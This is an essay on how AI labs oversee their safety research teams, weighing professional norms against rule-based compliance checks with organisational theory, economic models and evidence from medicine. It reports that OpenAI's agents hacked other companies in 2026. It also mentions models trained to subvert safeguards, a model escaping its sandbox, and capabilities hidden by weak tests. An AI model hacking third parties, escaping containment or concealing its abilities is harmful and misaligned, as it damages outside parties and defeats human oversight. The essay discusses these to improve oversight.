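# Professional norms and compliance checks in the oversight of AI safety research teams

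## What a safety research team does and the two ways to oversee it

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ safety research teams to find out whether those models are dangerous and to make them less so. The teams' findings can embarrass the company, delay a product or show outsiders how to do harm, so someone has to oversee their work. Overseers can rely on professional control, meaning the standards that members of an occupation learn, share and enforce on one another. They can also use compliance checks, in which they compare what researchers do, or the records they leave, with a written rule and attach a consequence to any departure from it. Most organisations of experts use both, and the right balance depends first on the researchers' daily work.

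### The work

Much of a safety research team's work is testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, describes one such job in its advertisement *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)*. The engineer builds automated tests of what a model can do in cybersecurity, in biological and chemical research, and in copying itself without human help. "RSP" stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published safety framework, which sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it does when it finds them.

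A test of this kind begins well before any model runs. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025) describes the steps from inside the team. Researchers work out what it would mean for a model to be dangerous in some field, how it could cause a catastrophe and which abilities it would need. They design tasks that require those abilities and build a sandbox, a closed computing environment where the model can attempt the tasks safely. Then they surround the model with software that draws out its best performance. This last step is important because a capable model looks harmless in a weak set-up.

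Other researchers run alignment experiments to test whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists projects such as training models to subvert the lab's own safety techniques and measuring how well they succeed. The same team assesses new models before release and works with outside evaluators.

Monitoring research concerns whether people or other systems can read a model's reasoning and actions well enough to catch misconduct. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* covers oversight of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* covers tests that track how and when unsafe behaviour emerges during training.

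OpenAI's agent safety staff also collect data from real failures to help prevent more. In the summer of 2026 the company's agents hacked several other companies, most seriously the software company Hugging Face, and OpenAI let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of that attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was the company's main technical contact for METR. His work therefore included discussing his employer's failures with outsiders.

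All of this work informs the decision whether to release a model. Anthropic's testers write capability reports for that purpose. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* describes a job that includes judging whether safeguards match the dangers found in testing, and explaining to non-technical colleagues why an expensive precaution is justified. Someone else usually makes the decision. OpenAI, for instance, put its safety governance under a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, in 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

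### What an overseer wants assured

An overseer of such a team has five things to worry about.

1. Honest results. At OpenAI, one researcher on capability tests may define the data, the grading method and the guidance on thresholds, which leaves plenty of room for a convenient choice. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on how the field vets its own work, a former OpenAI researcher described a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. That is one person's account, and it concerns publication, but the same temptation exists in an internal report.

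2. Independence from commercial pressure. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team on long-term AI dangers, wrote after leaving in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman answered that meeting their safety bar might push releases back and that this was acceptable, as Axios reported in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Neither statement settles how much pressure researchers felt. Pay is a quieter channel: both Anthropic and OpenAI offer safety researchers equity, so a researcher who recommends a delay may be recommending a loss to herself.

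3. Safe conduct of hazardous experiments. Researchers who train a model to evade safeguards, or who build a demonstration of a dangerous capability, create some of the hazard they study. The overseer needs to know that it stays inside the sandbox.

4. Proper handling of secrets. Safety researchers see unreleased models, security weaknesses and methods that would help an attacker. They also need to tell colleagues and outside evaluators enough for those people to do their jobs, so silence can be a failure as well.

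5. Sound use of any power to delay a release. A team whose findings can stop a launch may stop one on thin evidence, or let a dangerous one through because it has grown tired of being the obstacle.

### One test result under each control

Suppose a researcher is testing a new model three weeks before its planned launch. In the team's standard set-up, the model fails a series of hacking tasks and stays below the danger threshold in the lab's safety framework. When she gives it better tools and more attempts, it passes the tasks.

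Under professional control, the next steps depend on what she and her colleagues think a competent tester does. Her mentors taught her that a capability test should find the best performance a model can reach, so she treats the second result as the one that counts. Two teammates try to disprove it by looking for leaked answers and rerunning the tasks. Her manager, who has run such tests himself, asks her hard questions about it, and the executives receive the finding along with its uncertainties. If she had hidden the finding, her colleagues would have stopped trusting her work, and other employers in this small field would soon have heard why. Nobody had to foresee this case. But if the whole team had thought the extra tools unrealistic, they would have dismissed the finding in conversation, and no one above them would have known it existed.

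Under a compliance check, the lab's written rules, set in advance, require researchers to log every run with its settings and to get any result above the threshold to a named committee within two working days. Someone from outside the team compares the log with the report. An omission has a consequence whether or not the researcher meant well. The check also makes it harder for an executive who wants a quiet launch to talk her out of filing, because she can point to the rule instead of relying on her own nerve.

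If the rule is worded to cover only the standard set-up, a researcher who reports the first run and stops there has complied fully. The check protects a bad result once somebody has produced it, but producing this one depended on her judgement to try the better tools. No logging rule would have made her do that, and no log would have shown that the judgement was missing if she hadn't.

### Where the distinction comes from

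The classic description of the compliance check is in the German sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, which his widow Marianne published after his death, in 1921/22 (Sager and Rosser, 2021, *Weberian Bureaucracy*). Weber described an ideal type, a deliberately pure model with which to compare real organisations. In *Bureaucracy* (Weber, 1921), officials have fixed duties under general rules, higher offices supervise lower ones, people can appeal decisions to a higher office, and written files record the business. A compliance check likewise needs a rule, a record and a superior who compares them. Weber contrasted this way of governing with government by personal favour. The executive in the example has so little leverage because the rule applies whoever is asking.

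Weber also expected his officials to have thorough expert training, so he did not set expertise against rules. Sociologists drew a sharper contrast between the two later, when they began to study doctors, lawyers and accountants inside large organisations. The management scholar Mintzberg (1980), in *Structure in 5's*, based the contrast on what an organisation standardises. A machine bureaucracy standardises the work itself, through procedures that analysts write. A professional bureaucracy, such as a school system or an accounting firm, standardises skills. Its staff train for a long time before they join and then work with considerable autonomy. Its managers must be professionals themselves to have any power. It employs few analysts because complex work is hard to turn into procedures.

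A safety research team only partly fits Mintzberg's description of the professional bureaucracy. He placed that form in complex, stable settings, where skills have had time to become standard practice. For complex settings that keep changing, he described the adhocracy, in which experts from different fields form project teams and coordinate by talking to one another. Anthropic's capability testers design tests for abilities that no earlier model had, so their methods have not yet become standard practice. An overseer who leaves everything to "the standards of the profession" may find that the relevant standard is a few months old or does not exist yet.

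Mintzberg is useful to both sides of the argument. He warned that outside controls can push would-be professional bureaucracies into becoming machine bureaucracies, and thought both staff and clients regretted the change. But he also listed airlines and fire departments, which have special needs for safety, among the organisations suited to machine bureaucracy. A safety research team does expert work and also has a special need for safety. Mintzberg's typology is not enough to settle which form of oversight suits such a team, because it synthesises other people's research and he called its forms simplifications. It does suggest that the answer will differ from task to task. The management scholar William Ouchi made the choice depend on how well an overseer can measure the output and understand the process behind it.

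In *Professionalism, the Third Logic*, the sociologist Eliot Freidson describes professional control as a third way to organise work, distinct from markets and hierarchies. Consumers decide what work is worth doing and for how much in a market, and managers decide in a hierarchy. Under professional control, workers with specialised knowledge organise and control their own work, free of both. He thought the gravest danger to professions was the loss of what his publisher calls "ethical independence", the ability to resist using their knowledge merely for profit and efficiency. This independence is the second item on the overseer's list, and it is the best argument for professional control in an AI lab, because compliance checks normally serve the employer, which is also the source of commercial pressure. But Freidson was also describing an ideal type, whereas safety researchers work for managers,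 on models that the company owns.

### Why the people in charge cannot simply look

In most AI labs, the people with final authority cannot reliably judge safety research by reading it, so they cannot avoid choosing between the two ways to oversee it. The reason applies generally to what management scholars call knowledge-intensive organisations. Von Nordenflycht, in *What Is a Professional Service Firm?* (2010), defines these as organisations whose output relies on a substantial body of complex knowledge held by front-line staff. A fast-food chain does not fit this definition because, although it also depends on a great deal of knowledge, it keeps that knowledge in routines that a new employee can follow.

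Two difficulties follow in his theory. Skilled people are hard to direct and to keep, since they like autonomy and can find other jobs. The quality of their work is also opaque, meaning that a non-expert cannot judge it even after delivery. An acquitted client, for example, may not know whether the lawyer's argument made the difference. The problem is worse in safety research. When a team reports that a model showed no dangerous capability, the model may lack the capability or the test may have been poor, and the report looks the same either way. A research manager who has built such tests can often tell the difference, but a chief executive, a board member or an auditor usually cannot, and relies on signals such as the team's reputation.

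Von Nordenflycht gives two reasons not to copy law firms wholesale. First, he suggests that the informality of law and accounting partnerships, which scholars have often seen as a wise response to expert work, may be poor management that survives because professional rules dampen competition. Second, law firms need little capital, whereas AI labs need enormous amounts of it. Transformer estimates that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips (GPUs). Von Nordenflycht suggests that firms that depend on outside investors may have to centralise and formalise more. A safety researcher who resigns also loses access to the models she studies, whereas a departing lawyer can practise elsewhere. Von Nordenflycht illustrates his hypotheses but does not test them. On these hypotheses, an AI lab looks less like a partnership and more like a hospital, which also has expert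 staff and costly equipment.

### How far AI safety research is a profession

Not all knowledge-intensive work is a profession. Management consulting, for example, requires no licence and relies on the reputation of its firms. Von Nordenflycht, drawing on earlier sociology, names three features of a profession: a distinct body of knowledge, members' control over who may apply it, and an ideology, meaning a code of ethics or shared norms of proper conduct.

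Nobody needs a licence to practise AI safety research, and no disciplinary body can bar anyone from it. Anthropic asks alignment researchers for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, but no formal certifications, and its capability testers need no earlier research experience in AI. OpenAI is equally open to newcomers in agent safety. This may be reasonable in a young field short of people. Still, a doctor who falsifies a result can lose the right to practise medicine anywhere, while a safety researcher who does so can lose their job and reputation.

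In other respects the field behaves like a profession. Newcomers can enter through MATS, a programme that pairs them with mentors, and Transformer reports that applications to it rose about twentyfold in three years. To join the Alignment Forum, a selective website for research discussion, a writer must win the trust of existing members; working in the field is not enough. Loyalties also extend across companies. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes posts that describe efforts towards a common standard of monitorability across labs and a petition with 1,386 signatures that asked the US government to pace AI development. One signatory guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at the leading labs, which would include people outside safety teams.

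Members also cite shared norms in disputes with their employers. In October 2026, three safety researchers disputed their dismissal by OpenAI. The company cited its policies on sensitive information, while the researchers said they had kept to the "working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

The closeness that makes such norms possible can also weaken scrutiny. Transformer describes a field in which researchers, funders and evaluators are often friends, former colleagues or partners, and in which people can mistake agreement within the group for truth. Colleagues who know one another's work well can spot a careless test but may be slower to notice an assumption they all share. The field has no professional body to which an outsider could take a complaint about such an assumption, so formal sanctions rest mostly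 with the employer, whose commercial interest the overseer has reason to watch.

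## Deciding which work can be checked by rule

A compliance check needs something that an overseer can observe and compare with the rule. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, reasoned that an organisation can observe only what its staff do and what results from it. In his account, the possible checks, and so the choice of control, depend on whether the overseer can measure the output and whether people know which actions produce it.

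### Ouchi's four cases

Engineers understand perfectly how tin cans are made. A supervisor who sees every worker and machine in a can factory follow the right steps knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Rules about conduct are enough here, even if nobody measures the output.

A fashion boutique has the opposite problem. Nobody can write down what makes a good dress buyer, but the owner can measure how far each buyer has to mark down leftover dresses, how fast the stock sells and how much profit it makes. The owner should check those results rather than the buyer's methods.

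The Apollo moon programme allowed both kinds of check. Engineers could specify every step of the journey, and anyone could see whether the capsule came back. Ouchi advises using the cheaper check in such cases. Since a single failure would have been intolerable, it made sense to have hundreds of ground controllers monitor each step.

Neither check works in a corporate research laboratory. No set of rules will lead a scientist to a breakthrough, and people may need ten to fifty years to appreciate a discovery. Ouchi thought such a laboratory has to rely on what he called clan control. It recruits a few people whose long training has taught them what good work is, and it keeps up customs that reward the right attitudes, such as harsh questioning in seminars and publication in journals. Ouchi defended these customs, which can look quaint or useless, because people who cannot tell whether they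 are succeeding still need reminding of what they are trying to do.

Clan control works in the same way as professional control, through values that people learn from one another. Ouchi distinguished them by who shares the values. Members of a profession share them across many employers, while members of a clan share them within one organisation. In an AI lab, a safety researcher who takes her values from the field may resist a convenient test result. If she takes them from the company, she may want the launch as much as the executives do, which by Ouchi's standard would mean that the clan is working well.

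Rules also take effort to apply. Ouchi had worked with the parts division of a large company, where 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year while the warehouse needed about 1,400 people, some 150 of them managers. The buyers could compare competing bids and decide mostly on price. The warehouse foremen had to watch what people did, put a value on it and compare that value with a standard. Ouchi expected qualitative rules to take even more effort. In a safety team, a clerk can check the rule "record the settings of every run", but checking "give the model adequate tools" requires another expert.

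### What each control needs from people

Ouchi (1980), in *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*, added the question of how much people's aims conflict, which he called goal incongruence. Performance ambiguity is the difficulty of judging what each person has contributed. A market can work when people have very different aims, as long as performance is clear. A bureaucracy, by which Ouchi meant control by rules and superiors, is efficient when incongruence and ambiguity are both moderately high. A clan can work when ambiguity is great, but only if its members' aims hardly differ.

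Each form also depends on a minimum of agreement among its members. All three need a norm of reciprocity, the shared expectation that people give fair value for what they receive. A bureaucracy also needs its members to accept that superiors may direct and audit them. A clan needs both, plus agreement on a broad range of values and beliefs.

In return, a clan needs very little explicit information. A newcomer can look up a rule on the first day but needs years to learn the traditions that a clan's members rely on. Someone who has learned them, though, can work out what to do in a case that nobody foresaw. Rule-writers cannot cover every case, so they deal with the common ones and send the exceptions to a superior. In uncertain work, so many exceptions arise that they overload the superiors, and decisions get worse.

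Ouchi acknowledged that clans cope badly with turnover and with people from different backgrounds, because both interrupt the passing on of values. Clans can also go badly wrong before anyone corrects them. They are vulnerable to dishonest members because close colleagues notice subtle signs of good and bad work but cannot turn those signs into evidence that would hold up in an audit. A safety team that has doubled in size within a year may therefore have professional control among its senior researchers but very little among the rest.

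The worst case is a team whose performance is hard to judge and whose members have conflicting aims. Ouchi speculated that control of such a team becomes ceremonial. His example was the school system, which survives because society accepts its purpose, although nobody knows whether it achieves that purpose. A safety team could end up in the same position, because its test results are hard for outsiders to judge and its members may hold equity that gains value from a launch. The team's existence could then reassure the public whether or not its tests were good.

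Ouchi's theory implies that the lab must reduce either the ambiguity or the conflict. It could reduce the ambiguity by having a second team repeat important tests, which makes poor work easier to see. It could also reduce the conflict by no longer tying testers' pay to the success of the product. Telling researchers to follow professional standards would not reduce either problem.

### How a check on one task affects the others

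Checking the parts of a job that are easy to check may draw effort away from the parts left to professional judgement. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates the problem with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

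In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer hires a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees only imperfect signals of that effort and pays a wage that rises in proportion to them. The best contract maximises

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

where t is the list of efforts, B(t) the benefit to the employer, C(t) the cost to the worker and α the list of pay rates for the signals. The last term is the cost of making the worker's income depend partly on luck. It grows with the worker's dislike of risk, r, and with the errors in the signals, which Σ describes. The employer has to choose α knowing that the worker will then pick whatever efforts suit him best.

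The central result assumes that the worker's burden depends only on total effort, not on how it is divided between tasks. The worker therefore shifts effort towards whichever task pays more for an extra hour. If the employer cannot measure one of two tasks, that task earns no bonus, and the worker puts all their effort into the other task if it earns one. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the employer should pay a fixed wage, even if the worker does not mind risk.

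The proof also assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. That seems reasonable for researchers who chose safety work because they care about it, but less so for a team that nobody wanted to join.

A compliance check is not a bonus, but it can have the same effect if a researcher's standing depends on passing it. A simple illustration, which is not in Holmstrom and Milgrom's article, gives an idea of the size. A researcher has 40 hours a week. She spends m hours on checked work, such as documentation, and u hours on unchecked work, such as looking for mistakes in her own test. She chooses the split that maximises

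w√m + v√u

where w is the weight she gives to checked work and v the weight she gives to unchecked work. The square roots mean that each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. At the best split, one more hour is worth the same to her on either task:

w/(2√m) = v/(2√u), and therefore m/u = (w/v)²

Suppose the two kinds of work matter equally to the team, so that their value to it is √m + √u.

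| Weight on checked work | Checked hours (m) | Unchecked hours (u) | Value to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = v | 20 | 20 | 8.94 |
| w = 2v | 32 | 8 | 8.49 |
| w = 4v | 37.6 | 2.4 | 7.67 |

Doubling the weight on checked work cuts the hours spent on unchecked work by 60 per cent, because the split of hours depends on the square of the ratio of the weights. The team's loss is only 5 per cent, since the extra documentation also has value. Quadrupling the weight raises the loss to 14 per cent, and the researcher almost stops looking for her own mistakes.

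The loss grows if each kind of work is worth little without the other. For example, a well-documented test is worth little if it is faulty. With a value of √(m × u), the same three splits give 20, 16 and 9.4, so the team loses more than half the value under the third split. The formulas are only convenient choices and the percentages are not forecasts, but the split's dependence on the ratio of w to v does carry over. An overseer can therefore restore the balance by lowering the stakes of the check, or by having a respected colleague read the unchecked work and take it seriously.

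The illustration also assumes that another hour of checked work always earns more credit, but many checks give no credit beyond a pass. If a log takes two hours to complete and passes, a third hour gains the researcher nothing, and she has 38 hours left for everything else. The danger is greater when a check produces a running score, such as the number of tests each researcher completes in a month.

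Sometimes a check on one task helps with another. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the case for rewarding measured work is stronger when that work makes the unmeasured work easier. Recording the settings of each run may be an example, since the record can help a researcher see why two runs gave different results.

Rules can still be useful when nobody can measure the work itself. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the harder it is to measure performance, the more an employer should restrict staff's other activities. Many offices forbid personal phone calls, for instance, because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2 per cent of working hours. A ban removes a competing use of time, so it encourages the main work without anyone having to measure it. Similarly, a lab could bar its testers from product work in the weeks before a launch, even though it has no good measure of their testing.

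Another remedy is to divide the jobs differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that an employer who can split the work freely should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. Strict checks on one job then cannot draw effort away from the other. In a safety team, an operations specialist could maintain the access lists and run logs while researchers design the tests. But some work is hard to divide. A factory worker can always work faster on an item by taking less care, and a researcher running a test constantly makes small judgements that she cannot hand to someone else.

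### The test applied to a safety team

The table below applies Ouchi's two questions to eight tasks. The answers are judgements about typical versions of these tasks, not measurements taken inside a lab.

| Task | Can an overseer measure the output? | Do people know which actions produce it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to model weights, the files that make up a trained model | Poorly; a thief may leave no trace | Yes | Check conduct against rules |
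| Logging test runs and reporting results on time | Yes | Yes | Check the records |
| Containing a hazardous experiment | Yes, but often too late | Mostly | Check each step before the run |
| Running an established capability test | Partly; the score is visible but may be misleading | Mostly | Check the steps, and have an expert review the set-up |
| Breaking a particular safeguard | Yes, if the attempt succeeds | No | Check the result and leave the method free |
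| Designing a test for a new ability | No | No | Professional control |
| Judging whether safeguards are strong enough for release | Rarely, and only after release | No | Professional control, with a check that the reasons are on record |
| Searching for unforeseen failures | No | No | Professional control |

Controlling access to model weights is like running the tin-can factory. The lab may never learn that someone has copied the files, but it knows the precautions, which are to keep a list of approved people, remove those who leave and record every use. Containing a hazardous experiment is closer to Apollo. An escape by the model might be obvious, but by then the harm has happened, so the lab should check the sandbox before the model runs. The table's answer is only "mostly" because a capable model may find a way out that nobody thought of, so a written checklist needs an expert who is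 free to add to it.

When a researcher tries to break a safeguard, the lab can judge her work by its result only if she succeeds. A successful attack is easy to demonstrate, and nobody needs to know how she thought of it. A failed attempt could mean that the safeguard is strong or that the attacker was not very good. If the lab rewards only successful attacks, it learns about weak safeguards but gets no assurance about the rest. For that it needs someone who can judge how hard, and how cleverly, the researcher tried.

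The last three tasks call for professional control, but checks can still help preserve the records that colleagues need to exercise it. A rule can require a researcher to save her raw results, write down her reasons and record any disagreement. An auditor can sample those files without understanding all of them. The auditor can then confirm that the judgement is open to review, but another expert has to decide whether it was sound.

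Tasks also move between rows as knowledge changes. After researchers have used a new test on several models, they may agree on its steps, which an overseer can then check. A task can also move back when a later model can use tools that the old procedure left out. Rules for such tests need an expiry date or a way for researchers to question and adapt them.

### Evidence from other research and project teams

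Ouchi illustrated his conceptual framework with examples but did not test it on a sample of organisations. He warned that controls based on poor measurements would reward a narrow range of bad habits. Studies of real organisations, however, do not support a general rule that formal controls harm research.

Cardinal (2001), in *Technological Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, studied 57 drug companies. She distinguished controls on inputs (the skills and background of staff), behaviour (what staff do) and outputs (their results). She measured radical innovation by new drugs and incremental innovation by enhancements to existing ones. All three kinds of control were associated with more radical innovation, and input and output controls were also associated with more incremental innovation. These results contradicted her hypotheses, and they give some reason to doubt that behaviour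 controls should be reserved for routine work.

*Pursuing Product Modifications and New Products* (Cardinal, 1991), an earlier analysis of 45 firms, gives more detail about the controls. Research directors answered questionnaires about how they had run their laboratories in 1979–83, and Cardinal compared the answers with records of new and modified drugs from 1984–88. Firms that required more record-keeping and more frequent appraisals of researchers produced more drugs of both kinds. So did firms with more professionalised staff, meaning staff with longer specialised schooling and more contact with colleagues elsewhere. Firms with more precisely written rules of conduct also tended to produce more of both, but that relationship was not statistically significant.

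Professional staff and formal records were both associated with good results, so an overseer need not choose one for the whole team. However, the directors were recalling practices from years before. The 1991 firms had between 11 and 31,500 employees, and the averages Cardinal reported do not separate the effect of size from the effect of control. More important, a safety team produces nothing like a new drug, a visible output that a regulator has approved, and counting the team's reports would not show whether they are honest. Cardinal also studied whole firms, so her results do not show whether a particular check helps a particular task.

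Others have questioned Ouchi's concept of the clan. Alvesson and Lindkvist (1993), in *Transaction costs, clans and corporate culture*, compared his theory with existing case studies and concluded that mechanisms the theory leaves out also hold such groups together. They proposed three kinds of clan: economic-cooperative, social-integrative and blood-kinship. They also discussed how far managers can deliberately create a clan, and offered only tentative hypotheses about which kind matters when work is ambiguous. Alvesson, in *Concepts of Organizational Culture and Presumed Links to Efficiency*, argued more broadly that many writers exaggerate the importance of corporate culture.

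This criticism applies to AI safety, where colleagues are often friends. A team may be close-knit because its members enjoy each other's company, so a manager should treat closeness as only weak evidence that they hold one another to honest results.

Kirsch, Ko and Haney (2010), in *Investigating the Antecedents of Team-Based Clan Control*, looked for the conditions that produce clan control. Earlier research had mostly followed Ouchi in treating it as what managers use when they can measure neither conduct nor results. Kirsch and her colleagues surveyed 95 information-systems project teams and found more clan control in teams with more social capital, meaning stronger relationships among the people involved. They also found more of it when the project manager both knew the business and the application and observed how the team behaved. The survey shows associations in software projects and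 cannot establish that the same conditions would produce honest safety research.

Formal controls may help to create those conditions. Chua, Lim and colleagues described in *Enacting clan control in complex IT projects* how managers can use them to develop clan control. A required review meeting, for example, might give new researchers a regular chance to hear experienced colleagues criticise a test. To put the last three tasks in the table under professional control, a lab that stops checking them still needs a manager who understands the work and spends enough time with the team to see how it is done.

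## Setting up professional control

To put a task under professional control, a lab has to do more than remove the checks. It also has to choose people who hold the right standards, train them, state the standards, have colleagues review the work, make sure bad conduct has consequences and let researchers object. Evidence on how well such arrangements work is mixed and comes mostly from medicine, science and software development, so an overseer also needs to know how to recognize failure in each case.

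### Selection and apprenticeship

Choosing the right people matters most where nobody can check their work later. Hiring people with scientific training is less reliable than it looks. In a survey reported in *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, only a small majority of researchers showed commitment to sharing results, to organised scepticism and to judging claims regardless of who makes them. A small majority also thought that researchers should change their interests to get funding. A lab that wants people who will resist a convenient result should therefore test for that directly. Interviewers could give candidates a report that uses a faulty test to support the conclusion the company would like, then see who finds the fault and how plainly they describe it.

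Interviews like this take up senior researchers' time. They can also make a team more uniform, because interviewers recognise good judgement more easily when it resembles their own. Including an interviewer from another field would reduce that risk. If none of a year's recruits has persuaded the team to change a test, the lab may be selecting people who already agree with it.

Apprenticeship passes on unwritten knowledge, such as how long to keep trying before concluding that a model lacks an ability. A newcomer might rerun an experienced colleague's test, then design one under supervision, and only later report a finding independently. If twelve newcomers each need four hours of a mentor's time a week, mentoring takes 48 hours a week, more than one researcher's full-time hours. Managers under pressure to launch will be tempted to cut this time because no deadline depends on it.

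Mentors can also pass on mere habits. A surgeon writing for the Association for Academic Surgery noticed that many surgical residents considered only their senior surgeon's preferred way of doing a procedure, while medical students still asked about alternatives. An overseer can look for the same narrowing by asking apprentices of different mentors to criticise the same test. Apprentices who repeat their mentors' preferences but cannot defend them have not learned to judge a test for themselves.

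### A stated standard

Colleagues can appeal to a written standard when they disagree, but nobody checks it off a list as they would a compliance rule. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, requires every member to commit to ethical conduct, but describes its code as "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". A safety team's standard might include the sentence "report the strongest performance you could obtain, and how hard you tried", and two testers could still disagree about whether a particular effort was enough.

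Such a standard is easy to write, but it is less clear whether it changes anything. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 situations, most based on questions developers had posted online, and either chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

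The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for either students or professionals. Murphy-Hill told his university, NC State (2018), that a robust code was still admirable, but that the profession now had to ask what else could promote ethical behaviour.

This is weaker evidence against codes than it sounds. Both groups had read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code itself added. In a situation about the responsibility to report, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose one of the two actions, against 59 per cent of those who did not, but the groups were so small that the gap could be chance or a real effect. McNamara and colleagues also cite several earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and others that found no effect. Participants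 also spent only a few minutes reading the code, which is a poor substitute for years of working with colleagues who take a standard seriously.

A side finding may be more useful to someone drafting a standard. One of the situations resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official tests and cut pollution only during them. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write such software, while students who did not mention it were more willing. This is only a hint, since students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but it suggests attaching real cases to each sentence of a standard. A safety team could use cases from its own field, such as a model that passed a safety test because its developers had trained it on the answers.

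Overseers can easily check whether a standard still influences researchers' work by asking them what it contains and when someone last cited it in an argument about a test. Only 39 of the 105 professionals in McNamara's study knew that the ACM had a code of ethics.

### Review by colleagues

Surgeons discuss recent deaths and complications at a regular meeting called the morbidity and mortality conference. The sociologist Charles Bosk observed it during 18 months with surgeons in training at the University of Chicago in the 1970s. According to his account, as summarised in Virginia Quarterly Review's *Morbidity and Mortality*, the meeting also gave highly independent people a sense of belonging to one profession. Even surgeons who were used to keeping others waiting cleared their obligations to attend.

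A safety team could hold a similar meeting about findings that later evidence overturned. Suppose an outside evaluator gets a model to do something that the team had reported it could not do. The researcher responsible explains what she tried, her colleagues work out what would have revealed the ability, and someone changes the test. The meeting complements reviewing findings before they leave the team, because a reviewer who shares the tester's assumptions will miss the same things.

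The meeting needs candour as well as time, and researchers will be less candid if managers use what they admit there in appraisals. The lab should keep the meeting apart from discipline unless someone concealed a result. Attendance is a good early sign of trouble. If senior researchers stop coming, or only junior ones present mistakes, the meeting is serving only to train beginners. The overseer can also count how many pre-release reviews changed a report's conclusion. If none did in a year of difficult tests, the reviewers are probably withholding criticism out of politeness. The overseer could then, with the team's agreement, put a known error into a report and see whether anyone finds it.

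### Which errors colleagues forgive

Colleagues enforce standards mainly through small social penalties. Before Freidson developed his theory of professional control, he and Rhea studied how physicians in a large US clinic controlled one another. *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns* recounts that the physicians in this "company of equals" informally monitored whether colleagues kept to professional and social norms. Groups of this kind tend to match the penalty to the seriousness and frequency of the breach. A safety researcher who exaggerates a result might first be spoken to privately, then face harder questions about her next result, and eventually stop being invited to join projects.

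Bosk found that surgeons applied these penalties selectively. *The Moment of Patient Safety*, a study of clinical error in Britain's National Health Service, describes how the surgeons he studied forgave errors of technique and judgement if the person did not repeat them. They fiercely reprimanded what Bosk called normative errors, such as bad timekeeping, which they took as signs of bad character. His fourth class, quasi-normative errors, covered breaches of a particular senior surgeon's preferences.

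This is sensible, because difficult work produces honest mistakes, and people who expect punishment for them learn to hide them. A safety team should likewise forgive a tester who missed a model's ability and be severe with one who left out a run. But a forgivable error can still kill a patient, and the surgeons' leniency depended on somebody noticing repeated errors. In one of the hospital interviews in *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a participant knew that a trainee doctor had done a procedure incorrectly and that nobody had reported it, because he was still learning. If several colleagues each forgive one such mistake without recording it, nobody can tell that it keeps happening, so a team has to record errors to forgive them safely.

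Social penalties can also constrain people more than a manager's rules. A researcher can finish a form and forget about it, but her colleagues are there all day, and she cannot look up exactly what they expect. The pressure then discourages anything unusual, including well-founded doubt about the team's favourite method. An overseer should worry when everyone in a team works the same long hours and nobody can name a recent disagreement.

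### How often professionals report one another

When a colleague is unfit for the work and will not stop, small penalties do not help, and someone has to tell an authority. DesRoches, Rao and colleagues (2010), in *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences*, asked US doctors whether they had reported such a colleague. They sampled 500 doctors in each of seven specialties, and 1,891 of the 2,938 eligible doctors (64 per cent) responded.

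Of these doctors, 64 per cent completely agreed that physicians should report every significantly impaired or incompetent colleague. Seventeen per cent (309 doctors) had known of such a colleague at their workplace in the previous three years, and two thirds of that group had reported the most recent case. Many US states required doctors to report colleagues impaired by illness, alcohol or drugs, so some who did not report may have broken the law as well as a professional norm.

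Of the 309 doctors, 19 per cent had at some point not reported a problem because they believed someone else was dealing with it, 15 per cent because they thought nothing would happen and 12 per cent because they feared retribution. The first reason undermines a common argument for peer control, that a group will catch what one person misses. If three colleagues know of a problem and each independently has a two-thirds chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1/3)³, or 96 per cent. If each assumes that another has already reported it, the chance could be close to zero. A safety team can reduce this risk by naming one person to receive such concerns and confirm to each colleague that the report has arrived.

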